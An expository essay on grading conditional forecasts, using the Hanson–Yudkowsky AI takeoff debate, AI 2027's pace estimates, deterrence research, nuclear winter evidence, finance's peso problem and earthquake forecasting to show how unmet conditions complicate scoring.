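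Experts whose forecasts had failed often defended the reasoning behind them. Some said the conditions for the forecast had never occurred. Others said it had almost come true, or that only the timing was off. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, also lists bad luck in its summary of these defenses. Experts who rely on one big idea, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", used the defenses more than "foxes", who draw on many ideas.

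Any of these defenses can be correct. An election with low turnout doesn't test an expert's forecast that a party will win if turnout is high. The claim that fast takeoff is untested because AI has not reached the threshold is the same kind of defense. But experts choose their defense after they know the result, and they have little reason to be as critical of their successes, so they seldom volunteer that a correct forecast nearly failed.

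Tetlock's answer was the reputational bet, in which an expert said before the outcome was known how confident she was in her own view, how likely the outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. These numbers determine how much she should change her mind afterward.

Suppose an expert is 80 percent confident in her own view and thinks a reform has a 90 percent chance of passing if she is right, but only 30 percent if her rival is. The chance of the reform failing is then 10 percent under her view and 70 percent under her rival's. If it fails, the odds on her view move from 0.8:0.2 to 0.08:0.14, so her confidence should drop to 36 percent. If she drops only to 70 percent, she has made less than a quarter of the required change. Tetlock found that foxes came closer to the required change than hedgehogs did.

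A reputational bet can also include a condition, as long as the expert states it in advance. If she says that her 90 percent forecast for a reform applies only if the government survives until the vote, and the government falls before then, the bet is off and she doesn't have to update her beliefs.

Hanson and Yudkowsky left few numbers of this kind in 2008. A grader can ask their supporters today how likely each view made a close race between AI companies, but they will answer knowing that the race is close.

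### What it costs to test conditional forecasts

The economist John Cochrane objected that Tetlock had tested the wrong skill. He thought that nobody could do well at the unconditional forecasts in the study, but that hedgehogs are good at conditional ones, such as how much the economy will grow given a large stimulus or how much revenue a higher tax will raise. Hanson replied in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) that graders could test this claim too, by scoring only the forecasts whose conditions came true, and asked whether Cochrane would volunteer for such a test.

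Hanson acknowledged that this method requires many forecasts. If one condition in ten comes true, a study needs ten times as many forecasts to produce the same number of scores, and Tetlock's study was already enormous. Graders of takeoff forecasts can't make up for a missing trigger by collecting more forecasts, because all forecasts of what will follow self-improvement depend on the same event.

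Leaving out forecasts with unmet conditions can also make a forecaster look more accurate than she is. Suppose a columnist makes ten careful forecasts about conditions that each have a 90 percent chance of occurring, and ten wild ones about conditions that each have a 10 percent chance. When the conditions occur, she is right 80 percent of the time on the careful forecasts and 20 percent on the wild ones. A grader can expect to score nine careful forecasts and one wild one, and to find her right about 74 percent of the time. If all twenty conditions had occurred, she would have been right about half the time. The grade is fair only if her forecasts with unlikely conditions are about as accurate as her others.

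### The pundits of 2008

Donaldson, Doubleday and three other seniors at Hamilton College in New York State faced this problem when they graded American political commentators. In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, they evaluated 472 predictions that 26 columnists, politicians and television guests had made between September 2007 and December 2008. The commentators had picked their own subjects, unlike Tetlock's experts, who answered questions he had chosen. A correct prediction earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and a hedged one earned nothing. The students divided each person's total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten, so scores ran from −10 to 10.

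The students discarded every conditional prediction whose condition had not occurred. They explained that if the "if" part is false, the "then" part is "by default inaccurate as well". This reverses the material conditional, which counts a conditional as true whenever its "if" part is false, and it makes no more sense for grading. But discarding the predictions was reasonable, since it treated them much like called-off bets.

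The choice mattered a lot for Kathleen Parker, a columnist with only six testable predictions. Four were right and two were hedged. The students considered another prediction, which began "If Palin were to become President", untestable. The table shows how the other options would have changed her grade.

| Treatment of the Palin prediction | Parker's score | Category in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 6.7 | Good |
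| Counted as wrong | 4.3 | Bad |
| Counted as right | 7.1 | Good |

Sarah Palin never became president, so the difference between 4.3 and 7.1 has nothing to do with how well Parker understood her.

The students were harder on a forecast that had no condition. The columnist Cal Thomas had warned that the next terrorist attack was "coming soon", but according to his profile, no attack occurred. A grader can reasonably take "soon" to mean within sixteen months, though the word is vague. If Thomas had written that an attack would follow if the Democrats won, the students would have had only about two months after the election to test his forecast.

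The conditional predictions that remained in the sample were wrong somewhat more often than the others. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that this is because a conditional is "double-barreled", since its condition has to come true before the main prediction can. That can't explain the difference, because they had kept only predictions whose conditions did come true. The difference may be due to chance, since they tested 30 variables, and at the usual 5 percent threshold one or two would look significant even if none had any effect. The result is very weak evidence against Cochrane's claim that conditional forecasts bring out expertise, and few of these commentators were testing an economic theory.

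Side remarks also greatly affected the scores. David Brooks, a New York Times columnist, scored 5.8, which put him in the "good" category. Seven of his 19 predictions came from a single article on financial regulation, and all seven were right. One was that "oversight will be put in place", which the students considered easy. Without that article, he would have scored 3.3.

Other scores depended heavily on one event. Senator Lindsey Graham, a friend and adviser of John McCain, got 27 of 41 predictions wrong, partly because he repeatedly predicted, in different ways, that McCain would win the election. Counting each of these separately makes Graham look wrong about many things when he was mostly wrong about one. Graders who list Yudkowsky's predictions about small teams, modest hardware and deep insights can make the same mistake, because these predictions come largely from one view of how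 intelligence works.

Hamilton College's *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study* reported that most of the commentators did no better than chance. In the students' own figures, six were significantly better than a coin flip, four were significantly worse, and the other 16 had made too few predictions for a clear result. A small sample can't show that someone forecasts at random. Similarly, a handful of claims from the years before takeoff isn't enough to judge a theory of takeoff.

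### Grading the 2008 debate on its side remarks

The 2023 review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, by the blogger 1a3orn, put Hanson slightly ahead. 1a3orn used a single document, the debate book of about 700 pages, because searching the whole record of either man would have made it easy to pick out only good or bad predictions.

The review covered only claims with strong evidence, which left out the main question. 1a3orn described the claims it did cover as "incidental predictions", made during an argument about superintelligence. They were about topics such as how much computing power AI would need, whether AIs could share what they had learned, and how much AI would rely on knowledge from people. None of them was premise 4, that after the trigger the leader gains faster than rivals can copy.

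Even these claims were hard to score. 1a3orn judged that Hanson was right about whether AIs could share knowledge, but several readers judged that Yudkowsky was. They largely agreed about what researchers could do but disagreed about which facts the prediction was about.

Graders had a similar dispute about the role of computing power. 1a3orn thought Hanson had been right, since modern AI took off when researchers ran old methods on far more powerful hardware. One reader imagined sending either today's chips or today's papers back to 2008. The reader thought that researchers with the chips might eventually have invented today's methods, but that researchers with the papers would have gotten far quickly, even on the hardware of the time. That outcome would favor Yudkowsky's emphasis on insight, but no one can run the experiment.

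Another reader gave Yudkowsky some credit because a laptop can run a fairly good language model. Someone replied that such models are much dumber than the best ones and don't keep learning, whereas Yudkowsky had been talking about a human-level mind on a 2008 desktop computer. The reply is convincing about what developers have achieved so far.

A later assessment of 1a3orn's review compared predictions that cause such disputes to astrology. If people can't agree afterward on whether a prediction came true, its author may have been good at writing things that later readers would find correct, which is a different skill from forecasting. Both debaters are open to this criticism. 1a3orn advised ignoring people who boast of a great track record without pointing to specific predictions.

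One commenter would have postponed judgment on most of the questions, reasoning that Hanson thought the decisive period was still far away and Yudkowsky expected things to change a lot once an intelligence explosion began. Postponing judgment is sensible for claims about the explosion itself, but it would be too generous for claims about what AI would look like beforehand, because no event before the explosion could then count as evidence.

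### Garfinkel's essay on Yudkowsky's record

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, instead pointed to Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts that had gone badly. He used them in a 2022 EA Forum essay to argue that people should be less willing to adopt Yudkowsky's very high estimate of the risk from AI. As late as 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build an AI beyond the human level, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also included Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson, where the evidence is more open to interpretation.

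The two early forecasts are easy to grade because they came with dates. Critics of the essay replied that Garfinkel had mostly listed failures, and that it was unfair to judge Yudkowsky by what he had believed at 20. A list of failures leaves out the successes, so a grader can't use it to work out how often Yudkowsky is right. It can still show that he has been very confident and wrong about transformative technology, which matters to anyone who would accept his estimate on trust.

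The list is much weaker evidence about premise 4. Nanotechnology could arrive late, and Yudkowsky's team could fail to build an AI, without any effect on how fast a self-improving AI would pull away from its rivals. The failures should concern anyone who believes the premise because Yudkowsky does, but people who believe it because of the arithmetic of feedback should recheck that arithmetic instead.

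### Why neither simple rule is fair

Leaving out every untriggered claim affects some theories more than others, because graders then score only the claims that remain. Hanson's central idea, that innovations come from many places and spread, applies both before and after the trigger, so current events test it. Yudkowsky's central idea applies mainly after the trigger, so current events mostly test his remarks about the period before it.

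This kind of grading also rewards forecasters for saying less. If Yudkowsky had written only that a self-improving AI would leave its rivals behind, 1a3orn would have had little to grade. He lost points for his claims about how much hardware an AI would need and what its designers would have to understand. Future forecasters could decide to say as little as possible about the near term, which would leave graders with even less evidence.

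Counting untriggered claims as failures would be worse. A grader who did this in 2026 would mark Yudkowsky wrong because no AI had left the others behind, and Hanson right because rivals had kept up. But Yudkowsky's theory predicts that an AI will leave the others behind only above the threshold, so the grader would be scoring both men before that condition was met. By the same rule, an engineer who warns that a dam's failure would flood the village would be marked wrong every year until the dam broke, while anyone who expected no change would be marked right.

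To be consistent, the grader would also have to fail the opposite forecast. "If self-improvement begins, rivals will keep up" has the same unmet condition as "if self-improvement begins, one project will pull ahead". If the grader fails both, readers still can't tell which to believe, and failing only one assumes without evidence that it is the wrong one.

A fairer grader would keep the untriggered claims on the list, leave their scores blank, and say how important they are to the forecast. Readers could then see that Yudkowsky did somewhat worse than Hanson on the claims 1a3orn could score, and that the score doesn't cover the claim Yudkowsky cared about most. They could decide for themselves how much the scored claims reveal about that one.

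### The pace of *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo came close to this approach when they graded their own scenario in 2026. They estimated how fast AI had progressed relative to the scenario, rather than simply marking each prediction right or wrong. They first put the real pace at about 65 percent of the scenario's, and later at closer to 75 percent. They could not grade what happens after AI fully automates AI research, because that had not occurred.

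This turns "only the timing was off" into a number others can check. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and predicted that AI would speed up algorithmic progress by 50 percent about a year later. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those twelve months become about eighteen and a half, so the prediction falls due in October 2026. At 75 percent, they become sixteen, and it falls due in August. An event the scenario places in April 2027 would slip to about May 2028 at the slower pace and to December 2027 at the faster one.

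The timing defense would look more and more like an excuse if the estimated pace fell at every new grading, because the predicted dates would keep receding. So far the estimate has risen. But Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and a single pace can't show whether some of the scenario's predictions are on schedule while others will never come true.

The pace also can't be extrapolated beyond full automation, because the speed then starts to depend on how strong the feedback is. If the feedback were weak, the scenario could be off by many years about superintelligence even if it got the date of automation right to within a few months.

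In the fictional scenario, rivals are three to nine months behind the leader, a claim graders can already check. Leading models have typically held first place for seven weeks. That is only a rough guide to how far behind rivals are, but it suggests that the real race has been closer than the fictional one. This is modest evidence against the scenario's account of the lead, even though the scenario's trigger hasn't occurred.

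## How nuclear strategy, finance and seismology test theories about events that have not happened

Elections happen often enough to test political forecasts regularly, but nuclear strategy, finance and seismology also deal with events so rare or so terrible that researchers can't wait for more of them. Great powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, investors may go decades without a collapse, and some faults break only once in several centuries. Researchers in these fields have still found ways to test parts of their theories, and some of their methods would also work for an AI takeoff that happens only once.

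### Which crises test deterrence

Deterrence means persuading a state not to attack by convincing it that it would lose more than it would gain. Success is hard to recognize, because a state that doesn't attack may never have intended to. Lieberman (2014) points out in *Author's Response* that researchers could not test Cold War theories of nuclear deterrence, so they studied conventional crises instead.

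The political scientists Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, collected 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third state tried to protect it. A later version of their list had 58 crises, and they counted 34 of them, or 59 percent, as successes. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, went through 67 cases from the two versions and reached a very different result. According to Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, they discarded 53, accepted only 10 as real tests, and found at most two successes among those. (They set several others aside for lack of evidence.)

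Both pairs of researchers defined deterrence the same way but disagreed about how to tell whether a state had meant to attack. Huth and Russett relied on behavior, such as public threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein thought that governments move troops for many reasons, so they wanted documents and other historical evidence that the attacker had seriously intended to attack and that the defender had intended to fight. In *Testing Deterrence Theory*, Huth and Russett (1990) answered that such documents often don't exist and that keeping only cases with serious attackers would bias the sample. They also objected to counting a case only if the defender had demonstrated its resolve, because resolve might help deterrence succeed, and a researcher who requires it in every case can't test whether it does.

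The outcomes were also hard to classify. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin but did not attack it. Lebow and Stein note that an earlier study had scored this as a failure of American deterrence, while Huth and Russett scored it as a success because they asked only whether threats had prevented the use of military force. In the Munich crisis of 1938, a mixture of British and French threats and concessions stopped Hitler from carrying out an imminent attack on Czechoslovakia. A later study, *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, added compromise as a category between success and failure.

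Fearon argued that both sides had overlooked how crises begin. Suppose 100 states are each tempted to attack a neighbor. Twenty want its territory badly, and the other eighty would give up if they met real resistance. If the neighbor's protector looks weak, all 100 start a crisis. When the protector proves serious, eighty back down and twenty attack, so deterrence succeeds in 80 percent of the crises. If the protector looks firm from the start, only the twenty determined states start a crisis. Perhaps five of them back down, a success rate of 25 percent. The firm protector suffers fewer attacks, fifteen instead of twenty, but its success rate in crises is much lower.

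Fearon would expect Lebow and Stein to find few successes, because keeping only the crises with serious threats would have selected the determined attackers. His own check of the data partly supported this. Deterrence failed more often when the defender was allied with the threatened state or close to it, although both should have made its threats more believable. Trade between the two states was associated with success, which doesn't fit his argument.

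*Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a report from the Dutch research institute HCSS, concludes that statistical studies of deterrence can't escape selection bias and that case studies can't support general conclusions. Lieberman tried to avoid both problems by following the same rivals for decades. He thought that states learn from repeated defeats that force won't work, so an early failure of deterrence can contribute to a later success. Egypt, for instance, has not gone to war with Israel since 1973. His other example was the militant group Hezbollah, which by 2014 had kept its border with Israel quiet for more than seven years. Hezbollah resumed sustained attacks in October 2023, so whether that case counts as a success depends on when the grader assesses it.

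### Nuclear winter and two smaller fires

Nuclear winter is a conditional forecast that if a nuclear war set enough cities on fire, the smoke would block sunlight and chill the Earth's surface. In *Climate and Smoke*, a 1990 review, the theory's originators accepted that any such prediction was uncertain, but thought that recent research had greatly improved the physics behind it. Fires much smaller than those of a nuclear war can test some of the forecast's premises.

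In 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil fields. Carl Sagan, Richard Turco and Paul Crutzen, three of the scientists behind the theory of nuclear winter, used it to predict what the smoke would do. Turco warned that a month of burning could put three million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere. But according to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, the British Meteorological Office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory thought the effect on global temperatures would probably be small, and the leader of the Livermore group compared the worst plausible cloud to a bad day at the Los Angeles airport.

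The skeptics were right about Kuwait. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, by Hobbs and Radke, reports on research flights through the smoke that spring. Herring found in *Radiative properties, dynamics, and chemical evolution of the smoke* that it generally stayed in the lowest 6 kilometers of the atmosphere, where rain and snow removed it. The originators of the nuclear winter theory had underestimated this removal. Discover (1992) reports that in their model of a nuclear war, 75 to 90 percent of the smoke was not washed out, because they believed that oil and water don't mix.

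Yet the smoke did absorb sunlight as the theory required. It took in about 40 percent of the sunlight it intercepted, which at times heated the plume at a rate of up to 90°C a day. The Kuwait fires could not show whether such heating would lift smoke through the stratosphere, the dry layer above most weather, because hardly any smoke got that high. The smoke's low starting height was also weak evidence about a nuclear war, because hundreds of separate oil wells burn differently from a city.

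On August 12, 2017, wildfires in western Canada set off a thunderstorm that carried smoke up to about 12 kilometers, inside the stratosphere. Yu, Toon and colleagues tracked the smoke by satellite in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere*. It rose to 23 kilometers within two months and remained detectable for more than eight months. Simulations matched the observed rise best when black carbon, the soot that absorbs sunlight, made up 2 percent of the smoke. With 1 percent, the simulated plume reached only 18 kilometers.

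| What nuclear winter requires | Kuwait, 1991 | Canada, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Burning cities produce enough smoke | Not tested | Not tested |
| The smoke gets above the rain | No, it mostly stayed below 6 km | Yes, a thunderstorm carried it to 12 km |
| Sunlight heats the smoke | Yes | Yes |
| The heated smoke rises through the stratosphere | Not tested | Yes, to 23 km |
| The smoke stays there long enough to cool the surface | Not tested | Partly, since it disappeared sooner than a standard model predicted |

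The Kuwait fires counted against the theory and the Canadian smoke supported it, but they tested different premises, so neither was a test of the whole theory. In *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019), Brian Toon, who helped create the theory, says that scientists predicted the smoke's rise in the 1980s and first observed it in 2017. He was not a neutral judge, but he also acknowledged that the smoke's lifetime was 40 percent shorter than the standard model predicted, and he thought the cooling after a nuclear war might therefore end somewhat sooner than earlier studies had found.

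The test also covers only part of the predicted range. Smoke from burning cities should contain far more black carbon, and models predict that it would rise to 50 kilometers or more. Yu and colleagues estimate that the Canadian smoke contained about 6,000 tonnes of black carbon. A single nuclear weapon used on a city would typically produce about 50,000 tonnes. The observed rise to 23 kilometers gives scientists more reason to trust the models, but the prediction that smoke would rise from 23 to 50 kilometers still depends on those models.

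People also leave out the conditions when they repeat nuclear forecasts. One of the Kuwait forecasters complained to Discover magazine that in a "sound-bite environment" it seems as if "all the contingencies get dropped out".

### Prices that include an event nobody has seen

From 1954 the Mexican government held the peso at 12.5 to the dollar. In the early 1970s peso deposits still paid more interest than dollar deposits, because investors faced the risk of a devaluation. In 1976 the government let the peso fall, and it lost more than a third of its dollar value. An economist who looked only at the exchange rate before then might have mistaken the extra interest for free money that investors were ignoring. Economists now speak of a "peso problem" when prices reflect a rare event that is missing from the data.

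We can use prices of this kind to estimate how likely investors think the event is. Suppose peso deposits pay 4 percentage points more per year than dollar deposits, and a devaluation would cut the pesos' dollar value by 40 percent. The extra interest offsets the risk if the chance of a devaluation is about 10 percent a year, because 10 percent of 40 is 4. At that rate, a decade would pass without a devaluation 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), so a calm decade is little evidence that the investors were wrong.

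But the interest rate tells us only the product of the chance of a loss and its size. The same 4 points would fit a 20 percent chance of losing 20 percent, or a 5 percent chance of losing 80 percent. Investors may also demand more than the average loss because they dislike risk, in which case the true chance is lower than the price implies.

Economists have used the same idea to explain why, over the long run, American stocks have earned so much more than safe bonds. Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that investors were being paid for the risk of an economic disaster worse than any in the American data. Critics could reply that a large enough imaginary disaster can explain any return. In 2006 Robert Barro looked for real disasters and found 60 severe economic contractions in 35 countries during the twentieth century, a rate of about 1.7 percent per country per year. At that rate, a single country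 has about an 18 percent chance of going a hundred years without one. His cases were not independent, however, because many came from the two world wars and the Great Depression.

Hui Chen, Winston Dou and Leonid Kogan proposed a measure of how much such a model depends on assumptions that can't be tested against data, which they call its "dark matter". They estimate the model's parameters first from ordinary economic data alone, and then with the added requirement that the model explain asset prices. If the second estimate is much more precise, most of the precision comes from assuming that the model is true.

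A hundred years without a disaster are compatible with any annual chance of disaster from zero to about 3 percent. Suppose a model can explain stock returns only if the chance is between 1.6 and 1.8 percent, a range 15 times narrower. The uncertainty of an estimate normally shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so narrowing the range that far without the model would take about 15², or 225, times as much data, or 22,500 years of records. The model might still be correct, but its fit to stock returns gives little independent reason to believe it.

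### A quiet year at a bank

Banks test their risk models on losses that happen much more often than economic disasters. A typical model sets a limit that the bank's daily loss should exceed on only 1 percent of trading days. With about 250 trading days in a year, a correct model should produce 2.5 such breaches on average. The chance of none is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. A year without breaches is therefore weak evidence that the limit is too cautious, and it gives no information about how bad a breach would be.

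A quiet year can't rule out a limit that is much too low, because bad days tend to come together. If the bank exceeded the limit on 2 percent of days, independently of one another, the chance of a year without breaches would be less than 1 percent. But suppose the bank has no breaches in calm years and exceeds the limit on 10 percent of days in crisis years, and one year in five is a crisis. It still exceeds the limit on 2 percent of days on average, but the chance of a quiet year is now 80 percent. Under the bank's own model the chance is only 8 percent, so a quiet year favors the dangerous pattern by ten to one.

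International banking rules have long treated up to four breaches in 250 days as acceptable. A correct model stays within that number about 89 percent of the time. A model with independent breaches on 2 percent of days, twice the correct rate, stays within it 44 percent of the time.

### Parkfield

Earthquakes at Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas fault, seemed unusually easy to forecast. Moderate ones had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, about 22 years apart on average. In the 1980s scientists forecast another of about the same size around 1988, with about a 95 percent chance that it would come before 1993. They installed instruments along the fault to record it.

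The earthquake came in September 2004, about sixteen years late. Its magnitude was 6.0, close to the forecast, and it broke roughly the same stretch of the fault. Some finer details of the forecast were also wrong, since the break spread in the opposite direction from the one in 1966 and no sizable foreshock preceded it.

In 1993, a grader could already penalize the predicted date, even though the earthquake had not happened. The logarithmic penalty for giving a 95 percent chance to something that doesn't happen is 3.0. The claims about size and place could not be graded until the 2004 earthquake, and then did well. They were based on the fault and its earlier earthquakes, while the date also depended on earthquakes recurring at regular intervals. Past intervals had ranged from 12 to 32 years, which hardly justified such a narrow window. Forecasters had treated the early 1934 earthquake as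 an exception.

Parkfield still provided only one new earthquake. Other sections of the San Andreas are worse for testing a theory of timing. LibreTexts' *The Seismic Gap Theory* describes a section that last had a major earthquake around 1680 and quotes a scientist who called it "nine and a half months pregnant". Nobody can tell from that section alone whether it is overdue or whether the idea of a due date is mistaken.

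### Pooling the Pacific Rim

The due date is based on the seismic gap hypothesis. A large earthquake releases the stress on a fault, so the danger there should be low at first and rise as stress builds up again. The most dangerous places would then be the gaps, where no large earthquake has struck for a long time. Thatcher (1989) supported the hypothesis in *Earthquake recurrence and risk assessment in circum-Pacific seismic gaps*, reporting that major earthquakes fill such gaps "with remarkable order".

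Large earthquakes are too infrequent in California to test the seismic gap hypothesis there. But in 1979 scientists had sorted 125 zones around the Pacific Rim by their potential for large earthquakes, so results from many zones could be pooled. In *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, Kagan and Jackson (1991) compared that forecast with more than 40 large earthquakes over the next ten years and rejected the hypothesis. Places with recent earthquakes seemed more dangerous than usual, while the quiet ones had mostly stayed quiet.

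Supporters disputed how to read the 1979 forecast and which earthquakes should count. Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic Gaps and Earthquakes*, repeated the test with twenty years of data. An earthquake of magnitude 7 or more had struck about 48 percent of the zones with medium or low potential, but at most 5 of the 17 zones with the highest potential. If an earthquake had been one and a half times as likely in the highest-potential zones as in the others, the chance in each would have been 72 percent, and about 12 of the 17 should have had one. The probability of 5 or fewer would then have been about 1 in 3,000. If an earthquake had been twice as likely, the result would have been practically impossible.

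The supporters wanted to count only earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more. That weakened the test, but the result still counted against the hypothesis. The probability of so few earthquakes in the gaps was 2 percent if the chance of one there was one and a half times as high, and 0.1 percent if it was twice as high.

A later forecast by the seismologist Stuart Nishenko was much less open to dispute because it gave a probability and an expected magnitude for each of about 100 zones. *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis* (Kagan and Jackson, 1995) tested it after five years. Rong and colleagues found that after ten years it had predicted too many earthquakes of the expected size. When earthquakes up to half a magnitude smaller were also counted, the total was consistent with the forecast, but the forecast still did worse than one that assumed no gaps. Rong and colleagues also report that the supporters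 had not published a reply to the 1995 test.

The failure did not refute plate tectonics, which fixes how fast plates move past each other on average over long periods but doesn't require earthquakes to be regular. Rong and colleagues also kept the theory that earthquakes release strain built up in the rock, and rejected only the claim that this makes earthquakes predictable. Many seismologists ignored the result. Between 1995 and May 2003, at least 99 papers mentioned seismic gaps in their abstracts or keywords, and most accepted the hypothesis without addressing the conflicting data.

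### What carries over to a takeoff

| Method | What it requires | Use for a single AI takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing which cases count | A rule written before the outcome | Works fully |
| Partial triggers | A smaller event that meets the premise's conditions | Works for some premises |
| Implied rates | Traders who can collect if they are right | Hardly works |
| Measuring dark matter | A model with explicit numbers | Works, but only shows how far a model depends on assumptions |
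| Pooling | Many fairly independent cases | Works for ingredients such as copying speed |
| Splitting a forecast | Separate claims about date, place and size | Works fully |

The dispute over deterrence shows the risk of deciding after a takeoff whether it was a real test. Requiring a project to have pulled ahead before its self-improvement counts would be like requiring defenders to have shown resolve before a case counts as a test of deterrence. Fearon's argument also applies to evidence about how techniques spread between AI companies. Companies choose what to publish, and they have the most reason to hide whatever gives them the biggest advantage. So the copying that outsiders see may mostly involve less important techniques. Comparing the abilities of released models avoids part of this problem, but companies also choose which models to release.

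Premise 4 is that the leader gains faster than rivals can copy. It would be partly triggered if AI made one company's research much faster but the speedup didn't sustain itself. Writing code faster is not enough if research as a whole hardly speeds up, just as the heat in Kuwait's smoke couldn't show what happens in the stratosphere. If the company's research doubled in pace for a year, graders could see whether its rivals kept up, but they would still need a theory to extrapolate from a doubling to a hundredfold increase.

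Market prices are much less helpful. Suppose an AI company would be worth $100 trillion with a decisive lead and $1 trillion without one. Ignoring interest and risk, a market value of $1.5 trillion would imply about a 0.5 percent chance of the lead. That is consistent with a 50 percent chance of self-improvement and a 1 percent chance of a lead if it happens, or the other way around, so the price alone is not enough to judge premise 4. Investors who expect a takeoff to kill them or destroy property rights also have little reason to pay for shares that would be valuable only afterward.

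The dark-matter test can be adapted to AI forecasts without market data. If AI progressed ten times as fast, the leader's advantage would depend mainly on what fraction of its rivals' delay could shrink in proportion. No one has measured that fraction in a race so fast, so a model that confidently predicts either a large or a small advantage gets most of its answer from an assumption about that fraction.

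Researchers could provide some of the missing data by pooling cases. They might collect twenty episodes in which progress in some area of technology suddenly sped up, and record whether the leader's rivals kept pace. Suppose premise 4's reasoning implies that rivals keep pace 30 percent of the time, and the opposing view implies 70 percent. If rivals kept pace in 12 of the 20 episodes, the evidence would favor the opposing view by about 30 to 1, even though the count was nearly even. The episodes would have to be reasonably independent, so researchers could not count the same few AI companies repeatedly. Believers in a decisive lead could also deny that ordinary accelerations resemble one driven by self-improving AI. They would then need to explain the difference, as Rong and colleagues asked of anyone who still applies the gap hypothesis to a smaller region.

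Scoring the parts of a forecast separately requires no additional events. Suppose someone predicts that self-improvement will begin at a particular company by 2028 and give it a two-year lead. If self-improvement instead begins at a different company in 2033 and gives that company a two-year lead, the forecaster was wrong about the date and the company but right about the size of the lead. Parkfield's forecasters could base their expected magnitude on six earlier earthquakes on the same fault, whereas a takeoff forecaster has to derive the size of the lead from theory.
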